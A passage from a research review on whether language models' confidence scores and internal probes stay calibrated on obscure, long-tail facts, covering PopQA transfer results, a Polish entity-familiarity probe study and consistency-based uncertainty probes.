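BERT's own probabilities were badly overconfident on the five new datasets. When its highest probability was 0.6, the answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but 45% of the time on the new datasets. BERT's overall accuracy was 81% on SQuAD and averaged 39% on the new datasets. If only overall accuracy had changed, the odds correction for label shift would lower the 80% to about 37%. This is below the observed 45%, so the fall in accuracy is more than enough to explain the gap.

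Without passage length as an input to the calibrator, the system could answer only 51.7% of the questions. Passage length differs between datasets, so it could partly indicate the kind of question. Short factual questions have no passage, but the subject's popularity might provide a similar clue.

The second dataset helped most when it resembled the third. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use web page snippets, helped each other the most. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts. By analogy, calibrating on moderately obscure subjects might help with very obscure ones, but this experiment can't establish that.

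### From TriviaQA to PopQA

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) come closest to testing confidence scores on long-tail facts left out of calibration, in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*. They calibrated P(True), the probability a model gives to its answer being true, on one dataset and tested it unchanged on another. Their model, Qwen3-8B, reasons in writing before it answers. It got 62% of TriviaQA questions right but 21% of those in PopQA, which differs from TriviaQA in wording and relations as well as in popularity.

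There were two kinds of group. Topic groups came from clustering the questions. For the reasoning groups, a larger Gemma model answered ten yes-or-no questions about the original model's written reasoning, such as whether the reasoning expresses uncertainty or admits to guessing a fact. The table gives Brier scores on PopQA.

| Calibration | Fitted on TriviaQA | Fitted on PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.382 | 0.382 |
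| Same correction for all questions | 0.242 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.220 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.159 | 0.125 |
| Both kinds of group | 0.169 | 0.109 |

Every calibration fitted on TriviaQA improves on the raw scores, but only the version with reasoning groups beats giving every PopQA question the same score of 0.21, and only very slightly. That constant score would achieve a Brier score of 0.166. A developer could do about as well by checking a hundred PopQA answers by hand and using the resulting accuracy as the score for every question.

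Topic groups help a lot when fitted on PopQA answers, but little when fitted on TriviaQA. Reasoning groups transfer much better, probably because an admission of guessing means much the same on any subject. Even so, the typical gap between score and accuracy within PopQA topics was about 0.25 after fitting on TriviaQA, compared with 0.18 after fitting on PopQA. Ni and colleagues saw a similar loss of calibration when they moved their co-occurrence calibrator from one relation to another.

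Corrected scores can also be too low. When Fedorova and colleagues fitted a single correction on PopQA and applied it to TriviaQA, the Brier score worsened from 0.294 to 0.319, presumably because the new scores were too low for the easier questions. Something similar seems to happen within PopQA, where the worst topic still had a typical gap of 0.66 after a single correction fitted on that dataset. Since the model is right on only 21% of questions overall, this is probably an easy topic whose scores ended up far too low. Calibrating by topic cut the gap to 0.30.

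### Evidence from newer models

Newer models show the same gap where researchers have looked for it. In the clearest example among short factual questions, Zong and colleagues found that the ECE of GPT-5 mini's stated confidence was nearly three times as high on the least popular third of PopQA as on the most popular third.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* reports the same pattern for a Claude model as for Mistral. On Amazon data, 50% of the products it recommended for popular targets existed, compared with 40% for obscure targets, but its stated confidence hardly changed. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on the obscure targets was 0.349. If the scores were too high at every confidence level, average confidence exceeded accuracy by about 0.25 for popular targets and 0.35 for obscure ones. Withholding recommendations with low stated confidence reduced the share of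 invented products by only 0.02 percentage points in the median case.

Larger models can be better at ranking their answers on rare subjects without being well calibrated. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, the 32-billion-parameter model's stated confidence ranked its answers on the rarest diseases well but was not well calibrated. On the same diseases, AUROC was 0.78 for a model with 14 billion parameters and 0.51 to 0.57 for models with 7 or 8 billion. The good ranking was of limited use because the models were right on at most 5% of cases. When each model answered only the 10% of cases where it was most confident, between 2% and 18% of its answers were right, depending on the model.

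Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, tested five commercial models on PopQA. They asked each question 50 times, had GPT-5.4 group answers with the same meaning, and used the share of the most common answer as the sampled confidence. Choosing the most common answer and measuring its share on the same samples slightly overestimates the share, so they chose the answer from one half of the samples and measured its share in the other. On PopQA, this lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by only about 0.01.

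| Model | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, sampled confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.9% | 0.376 | 0.261 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5% | 0.277 | 0.389 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 50.8% | 0.459 | 0.307 |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 40.9% | 0.431 | 0.302 |
| Mistral Large | 38.9% | 0.472 | 0.474 |

Wang and colleagues show that neither score is usable on PopQA without calibration, even in recent models. They don't split these results by popularity, so we can't tell whether the errors grow as facts become less popular. Sampled confidence was better for three of the five models, but Claude often repeated the same wrong answer. On SimpleQA, another set of factual questions, Claude's average agreement was 0.835 and its accuracy was 48%.

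Reasoning before answering doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Reasoning models adjusted their confidence to difficulty much better than chat models when guessing people's age at death, but *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the opposite for stated confidence on PopQA. The table gives averages over several models of each kind.

| Score | ECE, ordinary models | ECE, reasoning models | AUROC, ordinary models | AUROC, reasoning models |
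|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| P(True) | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

The reasoning models may have been less accurate on these questions, which would explain part of the increase in ECE. But their answer probabilities were better calibrated than those of the ordinary models, so lower accuracy can't explain all of it.

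Calibration can still make a model's stated confidence look very reliable on PopQA as a whole. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence on PopQA from 0.618 to 0.029 by fitting an isotonic regression to answers from a validation set. But the lower figure pools famous and obscure subjects, so overconfidence on one group may cancel underconfidence on the other.

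## Internal probes tested from famous to obscure entities

A probe uses a model's activations, so it might detect that a name is obscure even when the model answers fluently. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) reports the most detailed test of this, measuring a probe's score and the model's accuracy at ten levels of popularity.

### A familiarity score at ten levels of popularity

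Brzezinka collected 1,200 real Polish entities, with 300 each of athletes, cities, writers and musicians. All have an article in the Polish Wikipedia, and Brzezinka divided each type into deciles by a year of page views. The dataset also includes 240 invented Polish-sounding names. Brzezinka checked that these names did not appear in Wikipedia and matched them to the real names in token length.

Twelve models from four families received a one-sentence question in Polish about each name, such as "Who is...?" Bielik is a Polish family. PLLuM's larger models are Llama and Mistral models further trained on Polish text. Google's Gemma-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 are multilingual families.

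For each model, Brzezinka trained a linear probe to distinguish entities in the three most popular deciles from invented names, using the activations at the end of the question. Brzezinka then applied the probe to all ten deciles, seven of which were absent from its training data, as in a test on held-out strata. However, the probe learned to recognise famous names rather than to predict whether the model would answer correctly. The table shows the rank correlation between the probe's score and page views among real entities, averaged over the four types.

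| Family | Model sizes (billions of parameters) | Correlation with page views |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik | 1.5, 4.5, 7, 11 | 0.351, 0.431, 0.441, 0.567 |
| PLLuM | 4, 8, 12 | 0.294, 0.359, 0.277 |
| Gemma-4 | 4, 12 | 0.093, 0.092 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7, 4, 14 | 0.076, −0.005, 0.111 |

The smallest Bielik model has a much higher correlation than the largest Qwen3 model, so size matters less here than training on Polish text. Comparing the PLLuM models with the models they were made from supports this. The correlation rose from 0.102 for the Mistral model to 0.277 for PLLuM-12B, and from 0.193 for the Llama model to 0.359 for PLLuM-8B. These comparisons are better evidence than the study's significance test across all twelve models (p = 0.0013), because models in the same family share much of their training data.

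In a pilot with six models, the average correlation was 0.75, but the pilot used only famous and very obscure entities, which are easier to tell apart.

The probes for Gemma-4 and Qwen3 could still distinguish real entities from invented ones, with AUROCs of 0.871 and 0.859 for the largest models, but they gave famous and obscure entities similar scores. One possible reason is that invented names look slightly different from real ones. A classifier given only the letters of a name reached an AUROC of 0.786. A probe that relied on spelling could therefore separate real names from invented ones without scoring a famous footballer above an obscure one.

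When Brzezinka put the same Polish names into English questions, the probes performed about as well, keeping 96–101% of their AUROC. When the names were also new to the probes, the probes kept 98–100% for Bielik but 74–93% for Gemma-4.

### Correct answers at the same ten levels

To compare familiarity with knowledge, Brzezinka took the largest model in each family and sampled five answers about each of 240 real entities, 24 from each decile. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the answers.

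Bielik-11B's accuracy rose steadily from 6% in the least popular decile to 68% in the most popular, and its familiarity score also increased with popularity. PLLuM-12B reached 43% in the top decile but was weak everywhere else. Qwen3-14B was right only 16% of the time even in the top decile and never declined to answer. When GPT-5.2 regraded a fifth of the answers, its grades matched Claude's on 89.8% of them, and Bielik's upward trend remained.

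Bielik's results suggest that familiarity may be a useful predictor of knowledge, though a correlation can't rule out overconfidence. Qwen3-14B's results are a clearer warning because its probe identifies real Polish entities fairly well and scores obscure ones about the same as famous ones, even though the model knows hardly any facts about either.

### A calibration error with more than one cause

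Brzezinka also tested whether a probe could be used to decide in advance when a model should answer, by training a calibrated version on other entities from the dataset and applying it to 240 real and 80 invented names. The probe's score estimates the probability that an entity is real. When used as the probability that the model's answer would be right, the score had an expected calibration error (ECE) of between 0.41 and 0.64 across the four models.

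Even a perfect detector of real entities would have a large error by this standard. It would give the 240 real names a score of 1 and the 80 invented names a score of 0, for an average of 0.75. Qwen3-14B gave mostly correct answers about seven of the 320 names, or 2%, so the detector would be overconfident by 0.73. For Bielik-11B, the share was 16%, and the detector would be overconfident by 0.59. The difference between what the probe learned and what the test measured could therefore account for the whole error.

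This difference is larger for rarer entities. A probe that gave every real entity a score of 1 would be overconfident by 0.32 on Bielik's top decile and by 0.94 on its bottom decile. The study reports ECE only for all the names together, so its results don't show how much of the 0.41 to 0.64 ECE comes from obscure entities.

Brzezinka then recalibrated the scores with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from the old score to the chance of a right answer. This reduced the ECE to 0.039 for Bielik, 0.049 for PLLuM, 0.063 for Gemma-4 and 0.000 for Qwen3. Brzezinka points out that a constant score could also reach an ECE of zero, so these low figures prove little. The curves were fitted to answers from all ten deciles, so the test doesn't show what would happen if a developer could fit them only to popular examples.

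### Ranking the errors

AUROC is more informative here. Brzezinka compared the probe with semantic entropy, which groups the five sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. The table covers only real entities, with 95% intervals in brackets. The Bielik count is calculated from its overall error rate.

| Model | Entities mostly answered correctly | AUROC, probe | AUROC, semantic entropy |
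|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | about 51 of 240 | 0.764 (0.70–0.83) | 0.805 (0.74–0.86) |
| PLLuM-12B | 25 of 240 | 0.722 (0.62–0.81) | 0.782 (0.67–0.89) |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 of 240 | 0.914 (0.80–0.99) | 0.806 (0.64–0.95) |
| Gemma-4-12B | unclear because of refusals | 0.409 (0.34–0.48) | 0.761 (0.71–0.81) |

The 0.914 for Qwen3 is the highest figure in the table but the least reliable, because it depends on only seven correctly answered entities. Brzezinka compared seven methods, and the best method for each of the four models was not significantly better than the runner-up.

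The AUROC of 0.764 for Bielik is based on more data, but popularity could explain much of it. If accuracy rose evenly from 6% in the bottom popularity decile to 68% in the top one, ranking entities by decile alone would give an AUROC of about 0.74.

Brzezinka therefore tested whether the familiarity score still helps predict errors when page views and entity type are already known. It did for Bielik-11B (p = 0.013) and Qwen3-14B (p < 0.001). The Bielik result is modest evidence that the probe picks up something page views miss, though a p-value doesn't show how much it adds. The Qwen3 result is doubtful because the model gave too few right answers to reliably fit a formula with several inputs.

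The paper also states that the probe is better than page views at deciding when Bielik should answer, with a score of 0.662 for the probe and 0.606 for page views. The score is the average error rate as the system goes from answering only its safest questions to answering all of them, so lower is better. Unless the two numbers are swapped, page views did better.

On the same measure, semantic entropy averaged 0.708 over the four models and the probe averaged 0.797. Nearly all of this difference comes from Gemma-4, without which the averages are 0.817 for semantic entropy and 0.825 for the probe. The probe also needs only one pass through the question, while semantic entropy needs five full answers and another model to group them.

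### Refusals counted as correct answers

Gemma-4 was the only one of the four models that regularly declined to answer. By one count, it refused 542 of the 1,200 times it was asked about a real entity. The grader had to judge whether each response was factually correct, and it often marked refusals as correct. The paper puts the share at about 88%, but across all four models the grader marked 327 of 543 refusals (60%) as correct, and all but one of the 543 came from Gemma-4.

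Gemma-4 refused mostly when a name was unfamiliar, so the refusals, which were counted as correct, had low familiarity scores. This pushed the probe's AUROC below 0.5 and made the probe appear to rank answers backwards. When Brzezinka removed the refusals, 149 entities remained, and the model was mostly right about 13 of them. None of the methods could then usefully separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

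Refusals don't depend on knowledge alone. Gemma-4 declined 52–64% of questions about people but 3% of questions about cities, which suggests its training made it more likely to decline biographical questions.

Familiarity can control whether a model refuses to answer. Brzezinka built on the entity-recognition features that Ferrando and colleagues found, and changed Gemma-4's activations along a single direction that separated known athletes from unknown and invented ones. Making famous athletes seem unfamiliar raised refusals from 24% to 100%. Making unknown and invented athletes seem familiar lowered refusals from 73% to 0%, and the model then made up biographies for them. Refusing based on familiarity is of limited use, though, if the model is also wrong about most of the entities it recognises.

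### A probe that holds up on obscure people

The main contrary result comes from Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SPANUQ*. Their probe gives a separate uncertainty score to each short claim in a longer response, such as a person's birthplace in a biography. They created its training labels as follows:

1. The model, Qwen3-14B in the main tests, writes a response, and another language model divides it into claims.
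2. Qwen3-14B writes 20 more responses to the same prompt, with some randomness.
3. The other language model checks whether each of the 20 supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it.
4. The label is the number of contradictions divided by the number of responses that support or contradict the claim. If 12 support it and 3 contradict it, the label is 0.2.

The probe learns to predict this label from the activations for the original response, so using it doesn't require generating 20 more. The table shows its results on biographies, grouped by the person's monthly Wikipedia page views. AUROC measures how well the probe separates claims with labels of at least 0.5 from the rest.

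| Popularity | Biographies | Claims | Average label | AUROC | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head (over 100,000 views) | 52 | 1,386 | 0.293 | 0.953 | 0.111 |
| Torso (10,000 to 100,000) | 84 | 2,150 | 0.322 | 0.951 | 0.128 |
| Tail (under 10,000) | 64 | 1,416 | 0.311 | 0.937 | 0.137 |

The probe is only slightly worse on obscure people than on famous ones. It ranks 6.3% of pairs in the wrong order, up from 4.7%, and its average error is about a quarter higher. Each group has only 52 to 84 biographies, so some of this difference could be chance.

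But the way Zhang and colleagues chose the test biographies removes the rise in uncertainty from head to tail entities, which is what usually makes a predictor overconfident. They sampled the test set to cover all levels of uncertainty evenly, and the average uncertainty label was about 0.3 in every popularity group. In the training data, which they didn't sample this way, it was 0.16 for head entities and 0.48 for tail entities. The tail biographies in the test are therefore more consistent than usual, and the head biographies are less consistent.

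A useless probe that gave every claim an uncertainty of 0.3 would look well calibrated in all three test groups. On typical tail biographies, where the average label is 0.48, it would understate uncertainty by an average of 0.18. The SPANUQ probe is far better than this, but its small loss on the tail is weak evidence of how well its scores would match the labels on a natural mix of obscure people. AUROC is less sensitive to the sampling because it doesn't depend directly on how many claims are uncertain.

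Obscure people weren't held out of the training data either. About 30% of the 2,000 people in the biography data had fewer than 10,000 page views a month, so the probe learned from many of them. Some people in this group aren't very obscure, whereas the bottom decile in the Polish study includes articles that nobody viewed all year.

The labels also measure consistency rather than truth. Five people outside the research team checked 2,000 claims against reliable sources. Among claims with a label below 0.5, 8.6% were false, mostly mistakes the model repeated in every response. Among the rest, 22.3% were true. A probe trained on these labels learns to treat repeated mistakes as safe, and the check doesn't show whether such mistakes are more common for obscure people.

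The result is still useful for a developer who can collect examples about obscure people. It suggests that a probe trained on examples from all levels of popularity can distinguish a model's stable claims from its unstable ones almost as well for obscure people as for famous ones.

### Correctness probes moved from TriviaQA to PopQA

No published experiment appears to train and calibrate a correctness probe on the popular part of a question set and then test its probabilities on the least popular part. The closest ones train a probe on one dataset and test it on another, so other things change besides popularity.

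Bhandari and colleagues tested their TriviaQA probes on both PopQA and HaluEval, another question set. They also compared their true/false design, in which the probe judges an added "True" or "False", with a standard probe that predicts from the end of the answer whether it is right. The table shows AUROC.

| Model | Probe | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | standard | 0.769 | 0.654 | 0.541 |
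| | true/false | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.653 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | standard | 0.752 | 0.694 | 0.642 |
| | true/false | 0.687 | 0.710 | 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | standard | 0.615 | 0.607 | 0.585 |
| | true/false | 0.732 | 0.678 | 0.573 |

A developer who chose a probe by its TriviaQA results would pick the standard design for Gemma and Llama, but that design does worse on PopQA, where it is barely better than chance for Gemma.

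HaluEval helps show how much of the loss comes from changing datasets alone. For Gemma and Qwen, the true/false probe's performance drops much more on PopQA than on HaluEval, so something about PopQA makes it harder, and rare facts are an obvious candidate. For Llama, the probe does about as well on PopQA as on TriviaQA.

Requests for clarification, which the grading counts as errors, don't explain this pattern well. They made up 21.7% of Llama's responses to PopQA questions and only 4.0% of Gemma's, yet Llama's probe lost the least. They could help a probe if they are easy to recognise.

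*The Detectability Gap* reports a smaller drop in performance for a different kind of detector. Trained on two datasets and tested on a third, the detector had an average AUROC of 0.748, compared with 0.793 on the datasets it was trained on. The hardest PopQA errors to detect were those a model repeats consistently, and subject popularity did not explain which errors these were (AUROC 0.41). This fits poorly with the finding that associated hallucinations mostly concern popular people, though the two studies define hard errors differently.

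In *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) compared five kinds of confidence score on eight Falcon, Mistral and Mixtral models and found trained probes the most reliable. They trained probes to predict P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer, on about 11,000 PopQA questions and tested them on the other 2,800. PopQA covers a wide range of popularity, so they could have tested how popularity relates to confidence, but they left that for later work.

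Probes can also fail for reasons other than the rarity of a fact. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), probes did about as well as chance on datasets with long answers, which averaged 37.5 words. A probe may do worse on a new dataset because of concept shift, where the activations still contain information about correctness but in a form that the old probe can't use. If so, retraining the probe on some answers from the new dataset might help.

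Familiarity seems to transfer more easily than correctness. In the earlier study of four Bielik models, Brzezinka trained familiarity probes on one type of entity, such as athletes, and tested them on another, such as writers. The average AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.99. The only large drops involved cities, whose questions began with "What is" instead of "Who is". When Brzezinka used the same wording for cities and writers, a probe trained on writers reached an AUROC of at least 0.999 on cities. A small change in wording can therefore make a probe perform worse even when popularity stays the same. This is another reason to be cautious about attributing performance losses between TriviaQA and PopQA to rare facts.

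### Unseen relations

For relations missing from a probe's training data, the best evidence still comes from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, whose probes trained on TriviaQA remained useful on birth years, cities and Olympic medals. Two design choices limit what their study can show about rare facts. To get enough right and wrong answers, they chose datasets on which the models had moderate accuracy, which excludes the very hard questions typical of long-tail facts. They also left the probe's score as a position along a line instead of converting it into a probability, so overconfidence can't be measured.

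Their probes worked well when trained on only 160 questions, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of 48,540. A separate probe for rare facts may need more questions, because the model answers fewer of them correctly. If it gets 5% of rare questions right, 160 questions contain only about eight right answers. A developer would need about 1,600 rare questions to get 80 right answers, the number that 160 popular questions provide at 50% accuracy.

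### Training a model to refuse

A model that has learned to say "I don't know" must also predict which questions it can answer. The equivalent test would train refusal only on questions about popular entities, then count wrong answers and unnecessary refusals at each lower level of popularity. No published study appears to have done this.

*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) reports the nearest experiment, a simulation that measured the accuracy of answers rather than refusals. Fine-tuning on the most popular facts made the model's answers about 10% more accurate than fine-tuning on the least popular. The advantage doubled when the test grew from the most popular 5% of entities to the most popular 10%, and it persisted as the researchers added less popular ones. It largely disappeared when they made the facts' frequencies more equal.

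Unlike probing, fine-tuning changes the model. Rare examples should help it learn when to refuse, but training on rare facts may also make it worse at recalling what it knows. The simulation trained the model to give answers, so this harm may not occur when the model is trained to say "I don't know". A test of refusal training would need to measure accuracy again after training, separately for each level of popularity.

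Existing data would be enough for a first test with probes. The Polish dataset has 120 entities in each decile, and Bielik-11B is right about 6% of the time in the lowest one. A developer could train a correctness probe on the top deciles and measure its overconfidence on the bottom decile, where the standard error of the accuracy would be about two percentage points. The bottom decile would have only about seven right answers, which is too few to establish whether the probe still ranks right answers above wrong ones.
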